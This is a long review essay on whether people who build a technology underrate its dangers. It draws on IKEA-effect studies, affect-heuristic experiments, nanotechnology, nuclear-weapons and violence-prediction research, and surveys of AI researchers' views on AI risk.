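Walasek, Rakow and Matthews (2017), in *When does construction enhance product value?*, separated the effect of making a thing from the effect of owning it. Their first study used small science kits, such as a launcher for a flying disc, and had 168 volunteers. Some assembled the kit, some assembled a different kit, some watched a video of the assembly, and some did none of these. The experimenters then told half the volunteers that they owned a completed kit and could sell it, and told the other half that they could choose between a completed kit and a sum of money.

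Owners who had assembled their kit valued it most, with a median valuation at least 56% higher than any other group's. Among non-owners, assembling the kit made no reliable difference to how much they valued it. In a second study, with Lego animals, the effect on price was too small to distinguish from chance. A third study, with a wooden butterfly, produced the same pattern as the first.

People can come to feel that a thing is theirs, or even part of them, without valuing it more. In the first study, assembling the kit affected how strongly people felt that it was theirs, and there was no sign that this effect depended on whether they really owned it. In the Lego study, Walasek and colleagues also asked how far the object had become part of the person's self, which is close to what identification means. People who had both built and owned the animal scored highest, even though building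 it had not reliably changed its price.

Other results suggest that people can overvalue what they make without owning it. In Norton and colleagues' experiment, students did not own the boxes they bid on, yet builders bid more than non-builders. Marsh and colleagues told 64 children that their monsters would have to stay on a museum wall, and the children still raised their valuation of their own monster more than that of an identical one. Whether ownership is necessary matters for AI because many AI developers own shares in their company, whereas Los Alamos scientists did not own the bomb. If attachment leads to overvaluation only when people own what they make, the effects of identification and conflict of interest will be hard to separate in people who have both.

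Children start to show the IKEA effect at about age five. In the first study by Marsh and colleagues, five- and six-year-olds raised their rating of a monster they had built more than their rating of an identical copy, but three- and four-year-olds showed no reliable difference. Because children's idea of themselves develops at about the same age, the researchers suggest that people value their creations as extensions of themselves. This would make the IKEA effect a small case of identification. The evidence for this explanation is mostly that the others fit badly, and the researchers themselves call it limited.

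Large teams build bombs and AI models, and sharing the work might weaken the effect. *The Influence of Collaboration and Culture on the IKEA Effect* (Marsh, Gil and Kanngiesser, 2022) tested this with 128 children in Britain and India. Half of them built a monster with a classmate and half built one alone, and the effect was similar in both groups and both countries. But a pair of six-year-olds is very different from a company of several thousand people, where one person's share of the work may be tiny.

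People can also feel ownership of something without doing all the work themselves. In the 2026 study *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, 42% of respondents said they could definitely have done a task without AI when they felt strong ownership of it, compared with 63% when they felt little ownership. Some respondents had wanted for years to make a children's book but could not draw. People's sense that an idea is their own may therefore matter more than having made every part by hand.

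A broader set of replications suggests some caution about all these price effects. In *Impact of ownership on liking and value*, Ziano, Yao and colleagues (2020) repeated three older experiments on ownership with 1,312 people. People still preferred letters that appear in their own names, and they still set a higher price for a bottle of wine when they imagined owning it. But the original study's large gap between owners' and buyers' prices for a camera almost disappeared. None of these experiments involved making anything, but they show that the effect of ownership on price depends a lot on how researchers measure it.

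### A portfolio that people liked but did not overvalue

The study most relevant to risk is about investment portfolios. A portfolio's risk can be measured, so researchers can test whether people think one is safer when they built it themselves. *MyPortfolio* (Brunner, Gamm and Mill, 2022) tested this in a preregistered online experiment with 496 Americans.

Each person built one of two investment portfolios, assigned at random. They adjusted the amounts of different shares, bonds and other assets until the portfolio matched a target for return and risk. Only one solution was correct, so nobody could tailor the portfolio to their own taste. Most people found the task rather complex, and most were proud of completing it. Everyone then received both portfolios and made the same decisions about each. For each portfolio, the researchers could compare the decisions of people who had built it with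 those of people who had built the other one.

Building increased attachment. The typical person felt "moderately attached" to the portfolio they had built and "slightly attached" to the other. But it had almost no effect on anything else:

| What the researchers measured | Portfolio the person built | The other portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest price at which they would sell, in experimental coins | 124.13 | 124.30 |
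| Share of occasions on which they sold after a gain or loss | 36% | 38% |
| Expected payoff | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Range they were 90% sure would contain the payoff | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

The last row measures perceived risk, since a person who thinks an investment is safe will give a narrow range. On price, the builders' valuations differed by 0.14%, and the data are consistent with a difference of at most about half a per cent in either direction. The first storage-box experiment had found a premium of 63%. Brunner and colleagues also gave people good or bad news about their investments, and builders did not interpret it any more hopefully.

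These builders did not rate their own portfolio as safer than a similar one. This is the strongest experimental evidence against the claim that creator bias follows automatically from attachment.

The result might not carry over to weapons or AI, mainly because everyone in the experiment saw a chart of possible payoffs, based on 18 years of real returns. That left builders little room for wishful thinking. Nobody had such a chart for the fallout from the first hydrogen bombs, and nobody has one for the worst harms that people fear from AI. Attachment may have little effect on people's judgment when they have good data, and more when they have to guess.

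The participants also followed instructions and made no design decisions. Brunner and colleagues mention a study by Merkle and Ungeheuer (2021) of investors who chose their own securities. Those investors underestimated more strongly how closely their portfolio followed the stock market, which is a real error about risk. Choosing may therefore matter more than assembling, although people who choose a share probably already thought well of it.

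A portfolio is also mainly a way to make money, and most people expect to sell it eventually. Brunner and colleagues think this is why attachment did not raise its price. Few scientists see their life's work mainly as a way to make money or expect to sell it. Finally, the two portfolios contained the same assets in different proportions, so building one involved much of the work of building the other. Some attachment may have spread to both, though not all of it, because people still felt closer to the one they had built.

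### From liking a technology to thinking it safe

Even if people reliably come to like what they make, this would affect their judgment of its risks only if liking a thing makes it seem less dangerous. The best-known evidence for this link concerns the affect heuristic, the tendency to judge a thing's risks and benefits by how much one likes or dislikes it.

Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Johnson (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, examined why people tend to rate a technology they consider beneficial as low in risk, and one they consider risky as low in benefit. People do this even though high-risk technologies often have high benefits, since otherwise they would fall out of use. A general feeling about the technology would explain the pattern, because a good feeling would raise the benefit rating and lower the risk rating. The researchers found that the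 pattern became stronger when people had to answer quickly.

The researchers then gave people information about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each person read about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology, but this also affected how they judged the side they hadn't read about. For example, people who read that the benefits were high tended to rate the risks as lower.

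*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendić et al., 2022) repeated this experiment in two larger studies and found the same overall pattern. The main exception was that reading about low benefits did not raise people's estimates of risk. This exception matters little for builders, who usually think the benefits are high.

Reasoning could also explain the result. People might infer that a very useful technology has probably attracted a lot of safety work, or that regulators would not allow it if it were unsafe. Efendić and colleagues found that a person's mood could affect how they link risk and benefit, which gives the emotional explanation some support, though both feelings and reasoning may play a part.

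These experiments are only indirect evidence about people who build a technology. The participants got their good opinion of it from a short text, and most of them knew little else about it. Someone who has spent years building it knows much more and may rely less on a general feeling. Studies of working scientists are better evidence of whether builders do.

The bomb scientists' opinions don't all fit the affect heuristic either. Teller's do, since he expected great benefits from nuclear explosives and little harm from fallout. But Hans Bethe and Philip Morrison were proud of the bomb and still feared it. If guilt makes builders dislike what they have made, the heuristic should make them judge it more dangerous.

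### Sticking with a failing choice

Escalating commitment means putting more into a course of action because one is responsible for it, even after it has gone badly. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to act as a company's financial officer. Some chose which of two divisions should get $10 million for research, while others learned that an earlier officer had made the choice. All of them then read that the chosen division had done well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two.

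When the division had done badly, students who had chosen it gave it about $13 million, while those who had inherited the choice gave it about $9 million. Responsibility for the choice made little difference when the division had done well. Students who chose the division probably already had a better opinion of it, but this selection effect would have raised their spending after success too, so it can't easily explain why the gap was so much larger after failure.

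Teller's persistence in 1950, when calculations were counting against his first design, looks similar. But Staw measured spending, not belief. A student could have added money to save face, or because they thought a weak division needed it, without becoming more optimistic. Mochon and colleagues suggest, plausibly but without having tested it, that managers who persist with failing projects may believe in them because of the IKEA effect.

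Some evidence from real companies supports this. *Escalation at the Credit Window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years and found that when senior executives left, their banks became more willing to admit that loans had gone bad and to write them off. The new executives had not made those loans. They also had a more selfish reason to write them off early, because they could still blame the losses on their predecessors.

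Feeling ownership of a goal can also affect whether people act on it. In *Optimized but Unowned* (2026), people felt less ownership of goals that an AI model had written for them than of goals they had written themselves. This difference in ownership accounted for 32% of the effect of authorship on whether they later acted on the goals. The study looked at personal goals rather than dangerous projects, but it suggests that ownership could make builders more likely to persist with a project and advocate for it, even if it doesn't change how risky they think the project is.

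### Circus artists and their rivals

Makers may know their craft better than anyone else and still judge their own work poorly. In *Balancing on the Creative Highwire*, Berg (2016) tested this with 339 circus professionals, including creators of acts and managers who decided which acts to put on. They watched videos of new acts and predicted how well each would do. Berg compared their predictions with the reactions of more than 13,000 audience members.

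Creators predicted the success of other people's new acts better than managers did, but they lost this advantage when they judged their own. In *Originals* (2016), the psychologist Adam Grant reports that creators who ranked their own act against nine others put it about two places too high on average.

This is some of the best evidence for creator bias because the same people judged their own work and other people's. The creators clearly had the skill to judge a new act, so ignorance doesn't explain why they judged their own less accurately. But Berg could not randomly assign people to create particular acts, and an artist may have developed an act because they already overrated that kind of act.

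The artists were also predicting success, not danger. With most technologies, people who overrate the chance of success might also underrate the danger. But bomb designers with the artists' bias should have predicted explosions that were too large, and in the Castle tests the designers more often predicted explosions that were too small.

### Taking a side

People can become biased about something they had no part in making. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, gave people information about a company for sale and assigned them to the buyer's side or the seller's. Some played auditors, who had to value the company. The seller's auditors valued it more highly than the buyer's auditors did.

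The researchers then asked for private estimates and paid people for being accurate. The gap remained, so the auditors apparently believed their own biased valuations and weren't only pleasing their clients. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, an earlier article for managers, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002) reported that the private estimates of the sellers' auditors were about 30% higher on average than those of the buyers' auditors.

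If taking a side changes private beliefs, a developer can be sincere and still be biased by their job. This makes conflict of interest harder to detect, because comparing what developers say in public with what they say in private may not reveal it. Sincere bias also isn't enough to prove identification, since an employee who joined last month and has built nothing could have the same bias as the lead designer.

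### The missing test

The experiments cover most of the steps from making something to misjudging its danger, but they used different people, objects and measures for each step.

| Possible effect | What researchers found | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Making a thing increases attachment to it | Yes, for boxes, toys and portfolios | The work took minutes or, at most, about an hour |
| Making a thing raises the price its maker puts on it | Often for household objects and toys, but not for portfolios | Results conflict on whether the maker must own it |
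| Making a thing lowers its maker's estimate of financial risk | No effect in one large experiment | Everyone saw good data on the risk |
| Making a dangerous thing lowers its maker's estimate of the danger | None of these experiments tested it | The central claim has no direct experimental support |
| A good opinion of a technology lowers estimates of its risk | Yes, with some exceptions | The good opinion came from reading, not from making |
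| Responsibility for a choice increases spending on it after failure | Yes | Spending may not reflect belief |
| Makers overrate the success of their own work | Yes, among circus artists | Nobody assigned the acts at random |
| Taking a side changes private estimates | Yes | The participants had made nothing |

Making a thing affects people's estimates of its risk in two opposite ways. People like a thing more when they have made it, and liking it lowers their estimates of its risk. But they also learn what can go wrong with it, as Theodore Taylor did from his work on small bombs. Only an experiment that measures the final estimate can show which effect is stronger.

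Such an experiment needs a product that could hurt someone but whose true risk the researchers can safely measure. One possibility is a program that controls an insulin pump for a simulated patient. Too much insulin can kill, and the researchers could run each program thousands of times to learn how often it gives an overdose. To make the harm real but small, they could deduct a little money from a donation to a diabetes charity for each simulated overdose.

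The researchers would recruit programmers and assign them at random to be makers or examiners. Each maker would write a program and make real design choices. Each examiner would watch a recording of one maker's whole session, including every test result, so that both had the same information. Both would then study a second program, written by someone else, with a similar true risk. They would estimate the chance of an overdose for each program, and the researchers would pay them for accuracy.

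The measure of creator bias would be:

(maker's estimate for own program − examiner's estimate for it) − (maker's estimate for the other program − examiner's estimate for that one)

Suppose makers put the risk of their own program at 2% and that of the other at 5%, while examiners put them at 5% and 6%. The result is (2 − 5) − (5 − 6) = −2 percentage points. Makers' estimates would be one point lower than examiners' for the other program and three points lower for their own. If the true overdose rate of the makers' own program was 2%, their lower estimate would be right, and they would simply have known the program better than the examiners did.

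A few additions to the experiment would separate the other explanations. Some makers, chosen at random, could receive praise for the elegance of their code, which is not evidence of its safety. If identifying with their work affects makers' judgment of risk, the praise should lower their risk estimates. Offering other makers a bonus if the program went into use would measure the effect of a conflict of interest. All participants should also say whether they would release the program and how valuable they think it is, to keep advocacy separate from risk estimates.

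The experiment would have to be large. Brunner and colleagues estimate that making something typically raises its value to the maker by 40% to 60% of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people differ. Suppose that making a program raises liking for it by half a standard deviation, and that each standard deviation of liking lowers the risk estimate by 0.3 standard deviations. The second figure is only a guess. The expected effect would be 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 standard deviations, and a simple comparison would need about 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Asking each person about two programs could reduce that number, but we would learn very little from a study of 50 programmers that found no effect.

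In a longer version, researchers could randomly assign engineering students to projects lasting several months and ask for their risk estimates every few weeks. If makers identify more with a project as they work on it, their estimates should match the examiners' at first and then slowly diverge. The researchers could then show everyone the true failure rates and see whether the makers changed their minds as readily as the examiners.

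## Developers compared with outsiders in other fields

No researcher has run that experiment, but several have compared people who make a real technology with people who use it or study its harms. The makers usually saw less danger than the people who study the harms, though they sometimes saw more than the general public. Violence prediction allows a firmer check, because researchers can compare a tool's forecasts with what people went on to do. In that field, a tool looked about twice as good in studies by its own designers as in independent studies.

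In most of these fields, developers and outsiders also differ in training, employer and earlier beliefs, and the studies seldom separate the effects of those differences from the effect of having built something.

### Nanotechnology's developers and toxicologists

Nanomaterials are substances that engineers manipulate at the scale of billionths of a metre. Particles this small have a large surface for their mass, which makes them more reactive, and some can pass through cell walls and build up in the body. Maria Powell interviewed scientists at a large American research university about the risks. Most of those who developed the materials told her they saw no new or substantial danger, while most of those who might later study the health effects worried that there could be one.

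Much of the disagreement was about whether the materials were new. If a nanoparticle is only a smaller piece of a familiar substance, existing safety rules should cover it. The developers also considered fewer kinds of uncertainty and were less likely to think the worries had a valid scientific basis. Powell linked the gap to the scientists' training, the information they came across and their dealings with other disciplines. Her study was exploratory and covered one university, so we can't infer from it how large the gap usually is.

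Johansson and Boholm (2017), in *Scientists’ Understandings of Risk of Nanomaterials*, found the same gap. Johansson spent a year among scientists in Gothenburg in 2003–04 and another in California, where he was working in 2009. He interviewed 74 developers and 29 toxicologists. Most developers did not think of nanomaterials as a hazard, and some showed what looks like attachment to them. One said the materials were "like babies" and needed educating. Another called carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon, a "sexy material" and said researchers had to give them "a little freedom".

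The toxicologists were less fond of the materials and more worried by them. They watched nanoparticles kill cells. One said it was always scary to see the sharp needles in a common clay under an electron microscope. This toxicologist had started the work without a mask but now wore one.

So affection and low concern went together, as the claim about creator bias predicts. But nobody checked whether the fondest developers were also the least worried, and the two groups had seen different evidence. Engineering students learn that the toxicity of nanoparticles belongs to a separate discipline, so many developers may never have considered the question. Timing also complicates the comparison, because Johansson did half his fieldwork before the risks were a common topic, and all the toxicologists came from the later, American half. He first heard a scientist compare nanotubes to asbestos in June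 2004.

The two groups also behaved alike. Both followed the same laboratory rules, which other people had written for larger particles. How strict the rules were depended mostly on how many people shared the room. At one machine, the rules required gloves for handling samples but forbade them on the keyboard. Although the toxicologists had expressed more concern in interviews, they wore a glove on only one hand, a method they called "the Michael Jackson". This exposed them to more of the material, and Johansson saw no sign that they had considered the added exposure.

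Which group was right depends on the material, as the toxicologists kept saying. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified one type of carbon nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans and found too little evidence to classify the others. The Gothenburg scientists who made nanotubes without protective clothing were therefore taking a risk they had not assessed. This is the kind of error one would expect from researchers attached to their work, but ignorance explains it at least as well.

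### When scientists worry more than the public

Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007) got a different result when they compared nanotechnology researchers with the public in *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*. They put identically worded questions to 1,015 American adults by telephone and to 363 nanotechnology scientists and engineers by post. They drew the scientists from a list of about 1,000 American authors whose recent work in the field other researchers had cited at least five times.

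The scientists were more optimistic than the public about benefits such as new medical treatments. The public worried more about five of the seven risks in the survey: loss of privacy, use by terrorists, an arms race, lost jobs and self-replicating robots. But the scientists worried more about the other two, pollution and new health problems.

This fits poorly with a simple version of the affect heuristic, in which liking a technology lowers every estimate of its risks. The scientists expected more good from nanotechnology than the public did, but also more harm of two kinds, which were the risks that technical knowledge would help most in judging. Scheufele and colleagues point out that scientists and policymakers had been discussing the lack of safety research for some time, while the news media had paid little attention to it. The public may have been less worried about these two risks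 because it had heard little about them.

The survey does not show that developers are free of bias, though. Its sample came from publications on nanotechnology, so it could have included people who study the hazards as well as people who make the materials. About 40% of the scientists and 31% of the public responded, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer. The results are also consistent with Powell's. Developers could worry more about toxicity than the public, who know little about it, and still worry less than toxicologists, so whether they seem cautious or complacent depends on which group they are compared with.

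### Nuclear waste, by discipline and employer

Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith avoided some of this problem by comparing scientists with other scientists. For *Politics and scientific expertise* (1993), they surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about environmental risks, especially nuclear waste. Life scientists saw greater risks than physicists, chemists and engineers did, both in nuclear energy and its waste and in the environment generally.

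Whatever their field, scientists at universities or in state and local government tended to see nuclear risks as greater than did those who worked as business consultants or for federal organisations or private research laboratories.

Federal employees don't share in a company's profits, so money is not an obvious explanation for the employer result. But the federal government was responsible for disposing of the waste, and some states, most famously Nevada, were fighting to keep it out. Scientists on both sides therefore worked for institutions with a stake in the answer, and the survey doesn't show which of them was closer to the truth. People also choose their employers, so a scientist who already worried about nuclear power might have avoided a job in a federal nuclear laboratory.

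The survey is weaker evidence about the effect of building a technology. Being a physicist is a poor proxy for having designed a reactor, since a physicist who never worked on one might give the same answers as a reactor designer. The life scientists also objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who had not agreed to them, and this view about which risks are acceptable could have influenced their estimates of how large the risks were. Statistical significance alone also doesn't show that the gaps were wide, because even a fairly small difference can be significant in a sample of this size.

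### The certainty trough

Donald MacKenzie's certainty trough divides outsiders into those who believe in a technology and those who don't. It came from *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his study of missile guidance. The United States tested its long-range missiles over the Pacific but would have fired them over the Arctic in a war. Nobody could test the wartime route, so engineers had to infer the missiles' accuracy on it. A University College London survey has since applied the certainty trough to AI researchers.

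The trough is a curve on a graph that plots a person's uncertainty against their distance from where people produce knowledge about the technology.

- At the near end are the engineers who run the tests and analyse the results. They are quite uncertain, because they know which assumptions went into the numbers.
- In the middle are people committed to the technology who use the numbers without producing them, such as a programme's managers. Their uncertainty is lowest, and this is the trough.
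- At the far end are people who distrust the institution or support a rival technology. They are the most uncertain of all.

Outsiders furthest from a technology's development could benefit from doubting it. The notes on MacKenzie's book from MIT OpenCourseWare list causes that people supported by questioning missile accuracy, including manned bombers, larger warheads and the cancellation of the MX missile.

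The curve is a plausible summary of interviews, but it is well known despite having little data behind it. MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, wrote that "several pieces of research" suggested the pattern, and he described the graph as schematic. Its axes have no units, and its points do not represent measured answers from a known number of people. To test it, researchers would have to ask people at every distance the same question, such as how far from its target a missile would probably land, and compare how wide a range each person gave.

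It also concerns certainty, which is different from perceived danger. An engineer who is unsure whether a missile will hit its target doesn't necessarily think the missile is more dangerous than a confident general does.

### Bomb designers and their computer codes

MacKenzie found some support among nuclear weapons designers for the idea that the people closest to a technology are aware of its uncertainties. His book *Knowing Machines* (1996) includes a chapter, written with Graham Spinardi, that draws on interviews at the American weapons laboratories. The designers relied on computer programs, or "codes", of up to a million lines. One said the codes explained 95% of the physics at best and sometimes only half. The designers considered a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25% of the measured yield. They also knew that a correct prediction did not prove a code right, because different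 models could produce the same total.

According to the chapter, weapons designers had to depend on their computer codes during the nuclear testing moratorium from 1958 to 1961, and some of the older staff left. One interviewee recalled that people began to believe the codes were "absolutely true". A test after the moratorium showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how the ageing of tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the explosion, would affect their weapons.

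This suggests that the designers' doubt came less from having built the weapons than from regularly seeing their predictions fail. When they stopped seeing those failures during the moratorium, they came to resemble the confident people in the middle of MacKenzie's curve, although they were still the weapons' designers. But the evidence is a few recollections from about thirty years later, and nobody measured the designers' confidence at the time.

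In 1993 Los Alamos gathered 22 leading current and former staff to discuss its future. One of them, a weapons expert, feared that plenty of people would be willing to certify untested weapons, "especially if they are certifying their own designs" or trying to please someone in Washington. The expert was describing both creator bias and conflict of interest, but as a prediction about colleagues, not a report of something they had done.

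Designers also had a reason to sound unsure, since their doubts supported the case against a test ban. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, Livermore's main product was nuclear tests, and no arms control measure could have hurt it more than a test ban. The laboratory argued that nobody could be sure ageing weapons would work without tests. Ray Kidder, a veteran designer there, was the only one to disagree in public, telling Congress that experienced judgment and remanufacture would be enough. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that some of what they heard was part of the fight against a test ban, and that some might be an elite's defence of its own occupation.

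That makes the trough a weaker reason to trust makers. Makers who admit doubts look candid, but those doubts may also bring in money for more research. The tritium error does show that the designers had some reason to doubt their codes.

### Climate modellers who trusted their models

The trough also depends on makers being the best judges of what they make. In *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen disputed this after observing and interviewing climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists who worked with them. The modellers use computers to simulate the atmosphere and oceans and project how emissions will change the climate. She found that the modellers were sometimes less able than users to identify the shortcomings of their own models.

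Some of those users worked at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado. They were mostly meteorologists trained to analyse real weather, and they wanted a chance to check the models. They complained of a "fortress mentality", and one said the developers had "built themselves into a shell" (quoted in Climate Audit's *Truth Machines*, 2006).

Lahsen also found it hard to place people on MacKenzie's horizontal axis. Several groups in different places contribute to a climate model, so someone who wrote the part that simulates clouds may be only a user of the part that simulates oceans. The same will be true of any technology that a large team builds, so a person can doubt the component they made while trusting all the others.

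The complaints came from people with a professional interest in the matter. Mikaela Sundberg, who studied how meteorologists compare models with data, notes that Lahsen's paper raises the question of whether experimentalists and modellers differ in their ability to judge a model. Meteorologists who work with observations could be expected to think that modellers need more observations. They may be right, but a complaint about modellers' closed attitude is weaker evidence than a list of errors that users found and modellers had missed.

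Lahsen worried people would use her study as "a cheap shot against modelers", according to Inkstain's *Trusting the Models* (2006). She agreed with a commenter that modellers as a group know the pitfalls well and partly correct one another. Inkstain also reports that one scientist she quoted said a modeller could easily get a bad name by publishing whatever the model produced and either pretending to believe it or really believing it. Most older projections of global warming have turned out fairly accurate.

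Too much faith in a model can also lead people to either overestimate or underestimate a danger. A climate modeller who trusts a simulation too much will overstate future warming if it predicts too much warming and understate it if it predicts too little. Attachment to a model of a danger therefore differs from attachment to a dangerous technology, although both can make people slow to notice mistakes.

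### Designers who test their own tools

Courts, prisons and psychiatric hospitals use standard tools to judge whether someone is likely to be violent. The tools' designers can earn money from manuals, training and work as expert witnesses, and they gain recognition if the tools perform well. Both the designers and other researchers publish studies of how well the tools predict violence, so researchers can directly measure how much difference it makes when designers do the testing.

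Singh, Grann and Fazel combined data on 30,165 people from 83 studies of nine common tools. About 31% of these people went on to offend. The researchers measured each tool's performance with the diagnostic odds ratio:

diagnostic odds ratio = odds that the tool flags someone who later offends ÷ odds that it flags someone who does not

A useless tool scores 1, and a higher score is better. Studies with a designer of the tool among their authors reported an average score of 6.22, compared with 3.08 for studies without one. A tool that flags 80% of the people who later offend would wrongly flag about 39% of everyone else if it scored 6.22, and about 56% if it scored 3.08. If the independent studies were right, a hospital that relied on the designers' studies would get far more false alarms than it expected.

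| Comparison | Designers' studies | Independent studies | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 6.22 | 3.08 | 2% |
| All tools, counting translators as designers | 4.45 | 3.04 | 13% |
| Tools that add up a score from fixed factors | 5.38 | 2.56 | 11% |
| Tools that guide a clinician's judgment | 8.60 | 5.07 | 26% |

The last column gives the chance of a gap at least that large if designers' involvement made no difference. Only the first row is below the usual 5% threshold, partly because designers' studies supplied just 12 of the 104 samples. But the designers' average was higher in every row.

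Translators often control a tool in their own country and may also profit from it, but grouping them with the designers made the gap smaller. This slightly suggests that creating a tool matters beyond having a stake in it. With so few studies, the result could easily be due to chance.

The main rival explanation is that designers use their tools more skilfully than others do. They know the manual, may train the assessors more carefully and tend to test a tool on the sort of people they designed it for. If so, they would be reporting their results honestly and correctly, but ordinary hospitals would not use the tools well enough to match them. Singh and colleagues found that neither the assessors' training nor their agreement with one another accounted for the gap. But they could confirm training in only 37 of the 104 samples, so they could not test this explanation thoroughly.

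The two sets of studies also covered different tools. About 40% of the independent samples (37 of 92) involved three tools that no designer in the analysis had tested. One of these, the Psychopathy Checklist, was originally designed to measure personality, not to predict violence. If it predicts violence less well than the other tools, it would lower the independent average even if the designers were unbiased. The gap was also clear only when the researchers counted people rated as moderate risk as high risk, and not when they counted them as low risk.

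Adjusting for offence type and for the age and ethnicity of the people in each sample did not shrink the estimated gap but made it less certain, with an 8% probability of arising by chance. Designers may also have left disappointing results unpublished. A real authorship effect seems likely, but "twice as good" is a rough figure, and some of the gap probably reflects skill and choice of tool.

A simple study could separate skill from bias. Designers would test their own tool and a rival's after the same training in each, and independent researchers would also test both. Skilled designers should get good results with either tool, but biased ones should do unusually well only with their own.

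Research on the authorship effect has a similar problem. Blair and colleagues found the effect in an analysis of three tools, where the average correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.37 in designers' studies and 0.28 in others. The designers of two of those tools then reanalysed the evidence and reported no difference, as did a master's thesis whose supervisors had designed other tools. The later analyses used different methods and included unpublished work, which may legitimately explain why they found no effect, but it is striking that they came from people connected to such tools.

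Designers or translators took part in 25 of the 83 original studies. None of the 25 declared this as a conflict of interest, although six of the 16 journals involved asked authors to declare such interests.

### Allegiance in psychotherapy trials

Psychotherapy researchers have studied a similar problem for decades under the name "allegiance", the belief that a particular therapy works and is better than others. Therapists know which therapy they are giving, whereas a drug trial can hide from doctors and patients which pill is real. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* lists several ways a researcher's allegiance could affect a trial's result. For example, the researcher might train the therapists poorly in the rival treatment or leave a disappointing trial unpublished.

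The size of the effect is disputed. In 1999 Luborsky and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 between researchers' allegiance and the results of trials that compared therapies, which would make allegiance almost enough on its own to predict which therapy would do better. When Munder and colleagues combined 30 meta-analyses in 2013, they found an average correlation of only 0.26, which accounts for about 7% of the variation in results. That is still substantial, because the differences between established therapies are often small.

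A correlation doesn't show that allegiance caused the results. Researchers may prefer a therapy because it did well in earlier trials, in which case their allegiance is a sensible response to evidence. Those who measure allegiance often infer it from the published article, and researchers may write more favorably about a therapy after it has performed better in their trial. Munder and colleagues also found that the correlation varied with whether the meta-analysts believed in allegiance bias, much as the authorship effect in violence prediction seemed to depend on which researchers looked for it.

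Researchers can make a therapy they favour look good without misreporting anything, by comparing it with a weak version of another therapy. Trials of humanistic therapy, which relies heavily on an accepting relationship between therapist and client, show how this bias could work. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* found that many of the researchers who tested humanistic therapy favoured a competing therapy, and that many trials did not deliver humanistic therapy as a full, genuine treatment. In earlier research, one form of humanistic therapy did as well as other therapies for depression once researchers controlled for allegiance.

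Greater skill is a less convincing explanation for the allegiance effect in psychotherapy than in violence prediction. The protocol for the D*Phase-study, a trial of two psychotherapies, cites a meta-analysis that found therapists' competence and adherence to a method generally had no significant effect on patients' outcomes. But competence had a modest effect in depression, so skill could explain part of the allegiance effect in some trials.

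### Discipline, employer and prior belief

A researcher can have an allegiance to a therapy that someone else invented, and therapists tend to choose approaches that already fit their beliefs. The correlation of 0.26 therefore includes both people who became attached to a therapy they made and people who took up a therapy because they already liked it, which is a selection effect.

The nanotechnology studies have a similar difficulty, because they cannot separate the effect of making a material from the effects of training and career choice. Suppose developers put the chance that a material is toxic at 5% and toxicologists put it at 20%. Training as a chemist might account for 10 points of that gap, choosing to work on new materials for 3, and making this particular material for only 2. Or making the material might account for all 15. Interviews with developers and toxicologists would look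 the same in both cases. Barke and Jenkins-Smith could separate discipline from employer because they had scientists from each discipline in each type of workplace, but every nanomaterial developer has chosen to develop nanomaterials.

Researchers could make a better comparison within the profession by asking people who make carbon nanotubes and people who make nanoclays to estimate the toxicity of both materials after reading the same toxicology reports. The two groups would have similar training, employers and general optimism about nanotechnology. If each group rated its own material as safer than the other group did, discipline and employer could not easily explain the difference. But people might have chosen the material they already thought was safer, so the researchers would need to ask doctoral students before they joined a laboratory and again a few years later. Laboratory experiments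 suggest that a feeling of ownership can form within an hour, but nobody knows whether several years of it would change a chemist's estimate of toxicity.

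## What AI researchers and company leaders say about AI risk

AI researchers are much more hopeful about AI than the public. But surveys have found little sign that researchers in companies see less danger than researchers in universities. Staff at frontier developers often take the largest risks more seriously than academics do, and several company leaders have said that AI could end civilisation. So if attachment affects these people's judgment, it doesn't simply make them see less danger.

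Their warnings don't prove that they are unbiased, however, because a builder can also be proud of having made something terrifying.

### How researchers compare with the public

In June and July 2024, researchers at University College London surveyed people who had recently posted papers on AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 replies. Of the respondents, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a British government survey of the public in 2023, the figures were 57% and 28%.

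About 15% of the public and 4% of the researchers gave neither answer. Without them, the shares become 91% of researchers and 67% of the public, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 24.

The two groups disagreed mainly about benefits. Among the public, 36% did not think AI could improve people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of the researchers. When asked to pick likely harms from a list, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. That suggests the researchers were aware of the harms, although picking a harm from a list doesn't show how large a person thinks it is.

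The researchers also described in their own words what worried them most. Only 3% named existential risks such as human extinction, while nearly a quarter named misuse or careless use. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that answers about misuse treat the technology and its creators as neutral and place the problem with the users. One might expect this view from people attached to their work, but two-thirds of the researchers also agreed that the creators of AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects.

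Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, found much more pessimism among both AI practitioners and the public. In 2025 they surveyed 76 people who research or develop AI and 212 members of the public, most of them European. In the survey, 46% of the practitioners and 83% of the public thought AI was having a negative effect on society, and 51% of the practitioners expected a negative effect in the future.

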